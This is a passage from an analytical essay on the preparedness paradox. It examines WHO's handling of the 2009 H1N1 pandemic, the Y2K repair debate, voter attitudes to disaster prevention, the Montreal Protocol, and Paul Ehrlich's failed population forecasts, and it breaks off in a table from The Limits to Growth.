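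Governments had to order vaccine in the middle of 2009, before they could know how severe the pandemic would be. France ordered 94 million doses, enough to give two each to about three-quarters of its people, and later cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 only 5.7 million people had been vaccinated, and 25 million doses were close to expiring. The vaccine had cost €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated. Part of the surplus would have arisen even if the disease had been severe, because experts had expected everyone to need two doses and trials then showed that one was usually enough.

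Whether France overspent depends on what it was insuring against. Suppose vaccination could have saved 30,000 French lives in a severe pandemic, and the government valued each life at €1 million. The avoidable loss would have been €30 billion, so by the cost-loss rule a €365 million purchase was worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 1.2%. These figures are invented, but they show why it could be sensible to place a large order in June and cancel half of it in January, when the virus had proved mild.

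Poland did not buy a large stock of vaccine. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, had set aside money to vaccinate two million people at high risk, but she rejected the manufacturers' terms, which would have made the state accept full responsibility for side effects and pay two to three times the price of ordinary influenza vaccine. Flynn presents the Polish approach favourably. Kopacz's objections to the contracts would have been just as sound if the virus had turned out to be deadly, but Poland would then have had very little vaccine.

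### The accusations against WHO

Flynn's inquiry grew out of a motion titled "Faked pandemics", which Wodarg had proposed in December 2009. In his report, Flynn accuses WHO and governments of wasting public money, frightening people without justification and distorting the priorities of health services, but he doesn't go as far as alleging that the pandemic was faked. In his view, WHO vastly overrated the danger at the outset and then refused to revise its position as the evidence came in. He was blunter in public, calling it "a pandemic that never really was" (PharmaTimes, *Pharma slammed over “the pandemic that never was”*). On 24 June 2010, the assembly adopted a resolution based on his report (PACE, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, 2010).

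Cohen and Carter looked for a motive and found that three scientists who wrote parts of WHO's 2004 guidelines on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had received money from companies that made them. Fred Hayden, who wrote the guidance on antivirals, confirmed that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. His guidance advised countries considering antivirals to stockpile them in advance, and Roche made the best-selling one, Tamiflu. The scientists said that they had completed WHO's declaration forms or that WHO required them. Two had also disclosed their ties in medical journals, but WHO did not publish the scientists' ties with the guidelines.

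WHO also kept secret the names of all the members except the chairman of the Emergency Committee that advised Chan on declaring the pandemic. It said secrecy protected the members from outside influence. Cohen and Carter identified one of them as Arnold Monto, who had also helped write the 2004 guidelines and had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline in 2009.

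This is good evidence that WHO handled conflicts of interest badly, but it isn't evidence that they changed any decision in 2009. The 2004 guidelines concerned stockpiles, and an expert who takes a company's money may still sincerely believe that its drug will save lives. Cohen and Carter wrote that planning for the worst remained sensible, and warned that WHO's credibility could become the pandemic's biggest victim.

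### What Fineberg's committee rejected and conceded

WHO denied that commercial interests had ever affected its decisions (Medical Xpress, 2010). A year later, Fineberg's committee, which had access to internal documents, found no evidence of attempted or actual commercial influence. It also reported that WHO had put off declaring Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. This delay is the best evidence against the theory that WHO acted for the manufacturers, who would have wanted their contracts activated as early as possible.

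Critics doubted that Fineberg's committee was independent. According to IP-Watch's *Possible WHO industry conflict on pandemic flu under investigation* (2010), 13 of the committee's 29 members already had a role under the international health rules that governed WHO's response. One was John Mackenzie, the chairman of the Emergency Committee, whose advice Fineberg's committee was reviewing. Mackenzie later resigned from Fineberg's committee.

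The review committee conceded a good deal despite its close ties to WHO. It found that WHO had never described the pandemic's severity in a consistent, measurable way. WHO had also changed its web pages without notice and then been reluctant to admit that it had helped cause the confusion. Keeping the Emergency Committee secret had fed the suspicion that WHO had something to hide. Five of that committee's members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged these too minor to exclude anyone but did not publish them until August 2010. It had stopped holding regular press conferences after declaring Phase 6, just when people most needed to know what the declaration meant, and took almost five months to answer the claim that it was serving the drug companies.

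Fineberg's committee replied to the charge of exaggeration that critics could fairly judge WHO only by what it knew at the time. This is a good defence of the decisions made in the spring and early summer, when the Mexican data were frightening and vaccine orders could not wait, but a weaker defence of what came later. Stöhr thought WHO had missed signs from the southern hemisphere's winter that the pandemic was mild, and WHO did not declare it over until August 2010. Keiji Fukuda, Chan's adviser on influenza, said he would rather face a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one without enough. The committee described this preference for erring on the side of safety as a core value of public health. It explains WHO's caution without a conspiracy, but it also suggests that WHO would be slower to announce good news than bad.

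When WHO finally named the advisers, Flynn judged them by the outcome, saying they had told the world it faced a grave emergency and "got it wrong" (PACE, 2010).

### Counting the dead

The case that the pandemic was trivial relied heavily on the number of deaths countries had reported to WHO. By late April 2010 that was 17,919, far fewer than are usually attributed to seasonal influenza. In 2012, Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, roughly 16 times as many, with a range of about 152,000 to 575,000.

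The lower figure counts only deaths in people whose infection a laboratory had confirmed. Most people who die of influenza are never tested, especially in poor countries with few laboratories, and many die of pneumonia or a heart attack that follows the infection. Dawood and colleagues instead estimated how many people in each age group had fallen ill and what share of them had died, then adjusted for the higher risk of death from respiratory disease in poorer countries. They attributed about 201,000 deaths to respiratory causes and 83,000 to cardiovascular causes. Their range is so wide partly because they had little direct data from Africa and South-East Asia, where they estimated that about half of the deaths occurred.

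*Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) used a different method, which started from national death records, and reached a similar estimate. A later review, *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, gives the result as 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009, based on 20 countries with 35% of the world's population.

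Comparing the confirmed deaths from 2009 with the deaths from earlier pandemics is equally misleading. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* explains that researchers calculated the millions of deaths in 1918, 1957 and 1968 from the rise in deaths from all causes, which captures far more deaths than laboratory tests do. Estimates for ordinary influenza seasons also usually come from statistical models. On a fair comparison, the 2009 pandemic was still much less deadly than the three before it and killed about as many people as an ordinary season.

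The pandemic's victims, however, were much younger than those of ordinary influenza, which kills mainly old people. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65. Fineberg's committee reports that the risk of death was seven times as high as in a typical season for children and 12 times as high for adults of working age. In the Netherlands, *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* (van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues, 2012) found a moderate impact overall but high mortality in young children. "Mild" was therefore a fair description of most people's illness, but not of the pandemic's effect on the young. Someone who dies at 35 loses perhaps 45 years of life, compared with about six for someone who dies at 85, so a pandemic with an ordinary death toll could do several times the harm of an ordinary season when measured in years of life.

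### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

The pandemic vaccine injured some people who took it, as the 1976 vaccine had. In August 2010, health authorities in Sweden and Finland began investigating cases of narcolepsy in children and teenagers who had received Pandemrix, GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine. Narcolepsy is a lifelong disorder that causes overwhelming sleepiness and, in many patients, sudden muscle weakness. Pandemrix contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response so that each dose needs less viral material.

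Nohynek and colleagues (2012) compared vaccinated and unvaccinated Finns aged 4 to 19. Narcolepsy was almost 13 times as common among the vaccinated, or about one extra case for every 16,000 people vaccinated. In England, Miller and colleagues (2013) estimated one extra case for every 52,000 to 57,500 doses given to children. Publicity may have led doctors to diagnose vaccinated children sooner, which would inflate both estimates. But several countries found an increase, and few researchers now doubt that it was real. Scientists still disagree about how the vaccine caused it and whether infection with the virus could do the same.

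The Finnish risk to young people was about six times the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome from the 1976 vaccine. Unlike in 1976, however, the virus was circulating. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that it killed about 1,300 Americans under 18, or roughly one in 58,000. A parent who knew both figures would have faced a difficult choice between a small chance of a lifelong illness and a smaller chance of death that the vaccine could reduce but not remove. Other vaccines against the same virus, including those without an adjuvant, showed no comparable increase in risk.

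Before the cases emerged, Flynn had complained that regulators had approved vaccines too quickly and that manufacturers had not tested all of them on children. He was right that the vaccines carried unknown risks, but ordinary trials would probably not have found this one, because a trial of 5,000 children would most likely have included no extra cases.

### Trust and vaccination afterwards

Attitudes to vaccination worsened sharply in France. Peretti-Watel and colleagues (2013) compared national surveys of French adults and found that the share with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Behaviour changed less. Among older people and others offered free influenza vaccine in France, uptake fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% the next winter. By 2016 the share of adults with an unfavourable view had dropped to about a quarter,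 still well above the 2005 level.

The timing suggests that the pandemic campaign caused much of this, but it doesn't show which part of the campaign was responsible. People could have objected to the exaggerated danger, the hurried vaccine, the cost or the industry ties. France also had an older controversy over the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 2010 a scandal over the diabetes drug Mediator gave people another reason to distrust drug companies and regulators.

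About 60% of Swedes took Pandemrix, and Sweden had one of the highest numbers of narcolepsy cases, yet around 97% of its young children continued to receive the measles vaccine. Trust in vaccines did not fare worse there than in France, where fewer than one person in ten had taken the pandemic vaccine, which suggests that a false or exaggerated alarm does not inevitably destroy that trust. How much people trusted the authorities beforehand probably mattered a great deal.

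### Bachelot and the missing masks

For years, comedians and political opponents mocked Roselyne Bachelot, the French health minister who had ordered the 94 million doses, over the unused vaccine. When COVID-19 reached France in early 2020, hospitals ran short of masks. The state had about 117 million surgical masks for adults, compared with around a billion a decade earlier, and no usable reserve of FFP2 masks, which protect the wearer better. Many commentators concluded that Bachelot had been right, and that the ridicule had frightened her successors into letting the reserves run down.

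Official records and the 2020 parliamentary inquiries show more ordinary causes. In 2011 the government's public health advisers recommended reserving FFP2 masks for the most exposed workers. In 2013 the state made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own staff. It then let its FFP2 masks expire without replacing them, and nobody made sure hospitals had bought their own. The agency that managed the reserves was also under pressure to save money.

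The state still had more than 700 million surgical masks at the end of 2017. Tests in 2018 showed that most of the old ones no longer met the required standard, and officials withdrew over 600 million. They ordered only about 100 million replacements, partly because they expected they could buy more at short notice in an emergency. In early 2020 this proved impossible because other countries were trying to buy masks too.

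The reaction to 2009 may have influenced some of these decisions. Auditors and parliamentarians had criticised the vaccine purchases just before the 2011 and 2013 changes, and a minister who remembered Bachelot's treatment had little reason to fight for a bigger budget. But most of the surgical masks stayed in the stockpile for eight years after the ridicule began, and then failed a quality test. Proving the link would require evidence from that time, such as a memo arguing for smaller reserves because of what had happened to Bachelot. Recollections from 2020 are not enough, because people already knew the outcome by then.

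The United States also entered 2020 short of masks, which shows that a government can neglect its reserve without a row like the one in France. It had handed out most of its reserve of N95 respirators, which are similar to FFP2 masks, during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them, largely for lack of money.

Some commentators have also blamed the criticism of 2009 for WHO's caution at the start of COVID-19. On 22 and 23 January 2020, its Emergency Committee could not agree that the outbreak was an international emergency, and WHO declared one only on 30 January. But according to the committee's published statement, several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency and disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. Fineberg's committee had recommended in 2011 that WHO find better ways to express how severe an outbreak was.

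## The Year 2000 computer problem and why successful prevention looks unnecessary

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way many computers stored dates. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing it because they feared that banks, telephones and power stations would stop working on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong. The repairs could have been the reason, because programmers had finished most of them by then, whereas the 1976 swine flu vaccinations began after the virus had disappeared. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted the money.

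### The two-digit date fault

Early programmers wrote years with two digits because computer memory was expensive, and most of them expected their programs to be out of use by 2000. Suppose a program pays a pension from the age of 65. In 1999 it works out the age of a man born in 1935 as

99 − 35 = 64.

A year later, when he should start receiving his pension, it calculates

00 − 35 = −35

and pays him nothing.

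Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, has said that he pointed out the problem with two-digit years on his first day at IBM in 1977, and that his managers told him to relax because it was 23 years away. In September 1993 he published the article "Doomsday 2000" in Computerworld magazine, and he became one of the best-known people warning about the problem.

The fear later spread from accounting programs to embedded chips, the small processors built into lifts, vehicles and factory equipment. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin describes how a plausible claim about old mainframes grew into a claim about electronic devices of all kinds. At the extreme, writers such as Gary North expected the fault to destroy modern society.

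### Repair and its cost

An organisation first had to list its computer systems, which many had never done. Its programmers then searched the code for dates, changed it and tested the result. They could rewrite every year with four digits, but a cheaper method was "windowing", which makes the program treat years from 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999 and years from 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. The pension program then calculates 2000 − 1935 = 65 and pays, but it will fail again in 2030. Some organisations set their clocks back instead. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), this temporary repair was the usual one outside the United States.

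Nobody knows what all this cost. The Senate committee collected most of the main estimates, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under the United Nations, gave another:

| Estimate by | Spending covered | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | About 100 billion |
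| International Data Corporation | United States | 134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | 200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | Worldwide | 320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | Worldwide | 500 billion |

The figures can't all be right, since the top of Gartner's range for one country exceeds the Cooperation Center's figure for private spending in the whole world. It is also unclear which spending should count. The Commerce Department pointed out that some organisations were buying new equipment a few years before they would have needed it anyway.

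### What failed in January 2000

The Senate committee listed hundreds of faults from around the world. It compiled the list partly from news reports and could not verify each fault or confirm that Y2K had caused it. The ground station of an American military intelligence satellite system failed. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late. A court computer in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. More than 15% of small businesses in France reportedly had trouble with their finance, personnel or production systems. The committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

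Some of the failures show what the repairs had prevented elsewhere. Shops that had not installed a free update to CyberCash, a program for handling card payments, charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had not updated its accounting software lost access to its accounts. The repairs caused other failures. In Manatee County, Florida, they delayed 20,000 utility bills by a month.

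Fears that embedded chips would fail turned out to be badly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the projection to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times smaller. The committee still judged the effort justified, because the earlier evidence had made the risk of doing nothing seem too great.

The warnings could also have caused damage. Australia's Treasury advised that the greatest immediate threat appeared to be a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. The Cooperation Center reports that some people stockpiled and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, but that there was no real panic.

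### Why a quiet New Year proved so little

John Koskinen, who ran the US government's Y2K programme, said shortly after New Year 2000 that the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work after early 1998. Many other people concluded from the quiet New Year that there had never been much danger. If the repairs did prevent a disaster, this conclusion is an example of the preparedness paradox.

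Suppose that without repairs there was a 60% chance of serious disruption, and that the repairs cut it to 1%. A sceptic thinks the chance was never above 1%, with or without repairs. On both accounts, the probability of a quiet New Year is 0.99. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone undecided between the two accounts on 31 December should still have been undecided on 2 January. Neither Koskinen nor his critics could use the quiet as evidence of whether the repairs had worked or had been unnecessary.

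The quiet New Year did count against the view that disaster would come despite the repairs. Anyone who put the chance of collapse at 50% after the repairs also gave a quiet New Year only a 50% chance, so the odds of that view relative to either of the other two accounts should have roughly halved.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people called this error the "prevention paradox", but when the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name in 1981, he was describing diseases in which most cases occur among people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. If 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of a disease and 99,000 others each have a 1% risk, the first group will have about 100 cases and the second about 990. If a measure halves everyone's risk, most of the cases it prevents will be in the second group, although each person in that group had little to gain.

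### Countries and firms that did little

Places that made few repairs are better evidence of how serious the danger was than places that made many. If an unrepaired country had a 60% chance of disruption, it had a 40% chance of a quiet New Year, compared with 99% if the sceptic was right. A quiet New Year in one such country should cut the odds of a serious danger to about 40% of what they were, and quiet New Years in five would cut them to about 1% if the outcomes were independent. Outcomes in countries that ran the same software would not be independent, so five such countries might provide little more evidence than one.

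Quiggin argues that some places did little to prepare and came to no harm. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Months before 2000, its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the fault was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Quiggin says that Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. None of these countries suffered a serious breakdown. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries had also made no repairs, and few had trouble when they reopened.

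He also thinks the evidence was available before the deadline. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers were already handling dates in 2000. Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is a good argument against predictions of mass collapse, but it doesn't rule out a few critical failures. If the expected number in 1999 was three, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number in 2000 would have been about six.

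Quiggin, who does not dispute that the fault was real, argues that organisations should have repaired only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and used "fix on failure" for the rest, as they did with other software faults. The cost-loss rule shows why this could be sensible. If checking a program costs $1,000 and a failure would cost $10,000 to fix, the check is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 10%. If the program runs a payment system and a failure would cost $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

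He blames incentives for how few organisations followed this plan. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the money saved, but would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything broke. A manager who recommended checking everything took almost no risk, because he could always credit his own programme for a quiet New Year.

### What defenders of the repairs reply

Defenders say Italy and similar countries were better prepared than they looked. The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies had repaired their own systems abroad and pressed their host countries to do the same. Late starters also had an easier job. Estimates in 1996 put the cost of repairing business software at $1 to $2 a line, and people expected it to exceed $4 by 1998, but automatic tools reduced it to a few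 pennies. By then, early starters had found out which machines contained faulty chips, and suppliers had repaired software used by customers in many countries.

If this hidden work had cut the risk in a supposedly idle country from 60% to 10%, a quiet New Year there would lower the odds that the danger was serious by only 9%, and quiet New Years in five such countries would lower them by 38%. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much repair work these countries had actually done.

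Quiggin replies that if late starters could borrow other people's work so cheaply, Australia should have waited and done the same. But somebody had to do the work first, and the Cooperation Center says the early starters were those who depended most on computers and for whom waiting was riskiest. Quiggin's stronger reply is that officials had said organisations must check vast numbers of individual devices, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a country could become safe in a few months by using other people's results.

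Lower dependence on computers helps explain why very poor countries had little trouble, but it doesn't explain Italy's case well. Older systems were also more likely to contain the fault, so countries slower to modernise should have had more trouble. The Cooperation Center's own index of spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, still ranged from $318 for Sweden to $2 for Bulgaria. Having fewer computers can't explain that gap, although cheaper late repairs might.

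The defenders' best evidence is the faults that programmers found before the deadline. Surveys showed that over 70% of American companies had already had Y2K faults by then, and the public had noticed almost none of them. A former software engineer, commenting on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, describes finding problems that would have affected a company providing pathology tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples were perishable and some tests were urgent, so even a short failure could have left patients without results. Quiggin accepts that the effort was worthwhile for organisations like this one. But he was on the board of an organisation that mainly published reports, where the official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

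He reads the 70% figure differently, arguing that if most companies had faults and repaired them without anyone noticing, fixing on failure evidently worked. Both readings are possible, because the figure does not show how serious the faults were or how many were found by testing before they could do any damage.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct way to measure how much damage the repairs prevented would be to run an unrepaired copy of each system with its clock set to 2000. Companies did something close to this when they tested their software, and their records would have shown how many faults stopped a service and how many only printed the wrong date. An inquiry in 2000 could have used a random sample of those records to estimate that damage.

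Researchers could also have compared firms that had installed a supplier's update with firms running the same software without it. The CyberCash and trucking cases offer such a comparison, and they suggest that the fault was real and its effects were a nuisance. But the committee listed these cases because something had failed, so they don't show how many firms skipped an update and had no trouble.

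A comparison of countries would need to measure the repairs each had completed by December 1999, since neither official spending nor public awareness is a good substitute. It would also need an honest count of failures. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

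No government carried out a study of this kind. Australia, which had spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, produced a 17-page report without any analysis of costs and benefits. It is reasonable to conclude that the warnings were right about business software and wrong about most embedded chips, and that some of the spending was wasted, though nobody can say how much. The wasted checks are easier to identify now than in 1998, because people learned by testing the chips that most were safe.

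Rankin (2000) reported in *Rankin On Thursday* that within a week of the New Year, before better evidence was available, some people were calling the scare a conspiracy by computer consultants. People who doubted global warming also began to cite Y2K as an example of experts exaggerating a danger. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) could not recall any of them supporting the Y2K sceptics before the deadline, when doing so would have been risky.

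### Whether voters reward prevention

If people judge prevention by what they can see, politicians have little reason to pay for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending in each county on disaster relief and on preparedness over the previous three years, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, but made no measurable gain from preparedness spending. The estimate for preparedness was precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one from relief.

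Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Yet preparedness appears to have been excellent value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this was worth about $49.4 million. The extra spending came to $6.7 million, a return of $7.37 for each dollar. When they also counted later terms, allowing for interest and the decay of things like flood defences, they estimated a total return of about $15 per dollar.

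Healy and Malhotra's $15 estimate is widely quoted without its uncertainty. The usual margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13 for the first term alone, or roughly $3 to $27 in total. The estimate is also an average for past projects, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects, further spending would achieve less per dollar.

Voters may ignore preparedness because they can't see what would have happened without it, which is the preparedness paradox. Healy and Malhotra list this as only one of several possible reasons. Voters may also prefer relief because it often arrives as a direct payment, while a levee benefits everyone a little. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage works, and a project's benefits may come after the president who funded it has left office. Election results alone can't show which reason matters most.

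Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. Prevention remained more popular after people read arguments for both, and people rewarded an imaginary governor more for spending on prevention than on relief. Gilens and colleagues also found that state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters fail to reward real politicians for prevention because voters seldom hear about it. Politicians may seldom mention it because they misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, state legislators typically think voters care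 more about relief.

Both findings could be true. Survey respondents learned what prevention was and which governor had paid for it, which few voters know in a real election. But learning that a governor spent money on flood defences is different from living through ten years without a flood and then judging whether the money was well spent. The imaginary governors differed in what they had spent but not in whether a disaster had followed. To test the preparedness paradox directly, researchers would have to tell some people that no disaster came and see whether they gave the governor less credit.

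### Why the ozone treaty gets the credit

People do sometimes credit successful prevention. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone there blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later banned nearly all production. The catastrophe did not happen, yet most people who know about the treaty regard it as a success rather than a response to a false alarm.

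One reason is that some of the harm occurred before the treaty. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. Two years later, research aircraft flew into the affected region and found that ozone was low where a reactive form of chlorine was high. This was good evidence that chlorine was the cause, and it did not depend on what happened after the treaty. Computer users had not experienced a comparable disaster by 1999.

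The ozone layer has also recovered slowly enough for researchers to measure the change. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the late 1990s and then declined, and by 2016 researchers could detect the first signs of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer. The hole still opens every spring, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the layer there would return to its 1980 state only around 2066. Someone who thought CFCs were harmless would have had no reason to expect ozone to recover as chlorine fell. If he gave that outcome a 10% chance and a supporter of the treaty gave it 80%, the recovery should multiply the odds that the supporter is right by eight. The quiet New Year of 2000 could not change the odds that the Year 2000 repairs had been needed, because it was equally likely either way.

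In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The episode was too small to reopen the argument about ozone, but it confirmed that scientists could tell from the measurements whether the world was complying with the ban.

Estimates of the full disaster avoided still come from models. In one published in 2009, uncontrolled CFCs destroy two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Nobody can observe that outcome, but the same chemistry explains the ozone loss and recovery that scientists have measured, so the estimate has far more support than Koskinen's claim about the end of the world as people knew it. Even so, in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talked about the ozone hole or acid rain, and suggested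 that neither had ever been anything to worry about.

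## Failed population and resource forecasts and their use against environmental advocates

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was badly wrong, and opponents of environmental measures still cite him as a reason to doubt other scientists' warnings, especially about climate change. But his failed forecast is weak evidence against people who use different methods.

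### What Ehrlich predicted

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) based his argument on how quickly population doubles. World population was growing by 2% a year, which doubles it in 35 years. Food production in poor countries had kept pace with population until about 1958 and then fallen behind. In 1966, after bad harvests, the world had 2% less food per person than the year before. Ehrlich saw no sign that families in poor countries would get smaller, as they had in rich ones. He thought new varieties of wheat and rice could gain the world a decade or two at most.

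In the first edition he predicted the famines for the 1970s. Within three years, in the revised edition of 1971, he had extended the deadline by ten years, to "the 1970s and 1980s". He also wrote that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve each year in the 1970s, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate".

The death rate fell instead, from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). Life expectancy also rose, from 57 years to 73, which matters because a young population can have a low death rate even when its health is poor. Food per person has grown by more than a third since the 1960s. Reason also reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The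 8.2% is the United Nations' estimate for the whole world, so the fall in developing countries was somewhat smaller, though still very large. Famines did kill a few million people in the 1970s, mainly in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia.

Ehrlich's figure of ten million deaths a year is hard to judge because he included people who died of disease after hunger had weakened them. About 17 million children under five died in 1970. If undernutrition contributed to 45% of those deaths, the share researchers later estimated for 2011, it was a factor in nearly eight million. On this reading his figure was fairly close, but the deaths were already occurring and were about to decline, rather than marking the start of a new disaster.

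He did better on population, which has grown from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion. At 2% a year it would have reached about 11 billion. It grew more slowly because women now have just over two children on average, down from about five in 1968, and this was the change he had seen no sign of.

Critics also cite predictions that Ehrlich made less firmly. He once said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, which implies a 50% chance. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* reports this as a flat statement that England "will not exist". His estimate was still foolish, but England's survival should only have halved the odds that he was right rather than a sceptic who put the chance at 1%. Retro Report lists a forecast that 65 million Americans would starve, and The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*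 lists one that American life expectancy would drop to 42 by 1980. Both come from magazine pieces in which he wrote imaginary histories of the coming years.

### The reply that farming averted the famines

Ehrlich's defenders often reply that better crops and family planning prevented the famines, which would mean that the preparedness paradox damaged his reputation. This is partly true. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted the new varieties, without which many more people would have gone hungry.

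But Ehrlich had ruled this defence out by writing that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs". Someone who predicts famine unless farmers change their methods can claim some credit when they change and no famine comes, but a prediction that nothing can prevent famine is simply wrong if none comes. Ehrlich also published after plant breeders had developed the wheat and Indian farmers had begun sowing it, so he can't take credit for that work, though earlier warnings about hunger may deserve some.

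His theory of famine was also faulty. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1981 that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. People starved because floods had left labourers without wages while the price of rice rose sharply. A forecaster who looks only at food per person will miss famines like this one and predict others that trade, wages or relief can prevent.

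The world also did not adopt the remedy Ehrlich thought essential, population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". India sterilised millions of people under heavy pressure in 1976 and 1977, and China limited most couples to one child for decades, but fertility also fell steeply in Bangladesh, which relied mainly on voluntary family planning. Compulsion is a large part of the case against Ehrlich, and that criticism would apply even if the famines he forecast had happened. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects to a tribute in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) that called him a visionary, because he had wanted the United States to send India helicopters and surgical instruments for a campaign of forced sterilisation.

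Down To Earth defends the warnings as overstated but plausible at the time, since other respected scientists shared his fears. This is a fair defence of being worried in 1968, but it doesn't justify his certainty, which made the failure so damaging to his credibility.

### The scenarios in *The Limits to Growth*

Many people remember *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) as an equally failed prophecy, with less reason. The book describes a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. The model linked population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution. As industry grows in the model, it uses up the richest mineral deposits, so a rising share of investment goes into extracting poorer ones. Eventually too little investment is left to replace worn-out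 factories and support farming. Industrial output falls, food production follows, and deaths rise.

The team ran the model about a dozen times with different assumptions. In the "standard run", where people carry on as before, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience. In other runs, societies limit their own growth and avoid collapse. No run shows the world collapsing by 2000.

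The supposed predictions of exhaustion by 2000 come from a table of mineral reserves. For each mineral it gives the number of years that known reserves would last at constant use, the number if use kept growing, and the number if use kept growing but reserves proved five times larger. Wikipedia's *The Limits to Growth* reproduces some of the entries:

| Mineral | Growth in use per year | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
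|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 years | 95 years | 154 years |
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 years | 9 years | 29 years |

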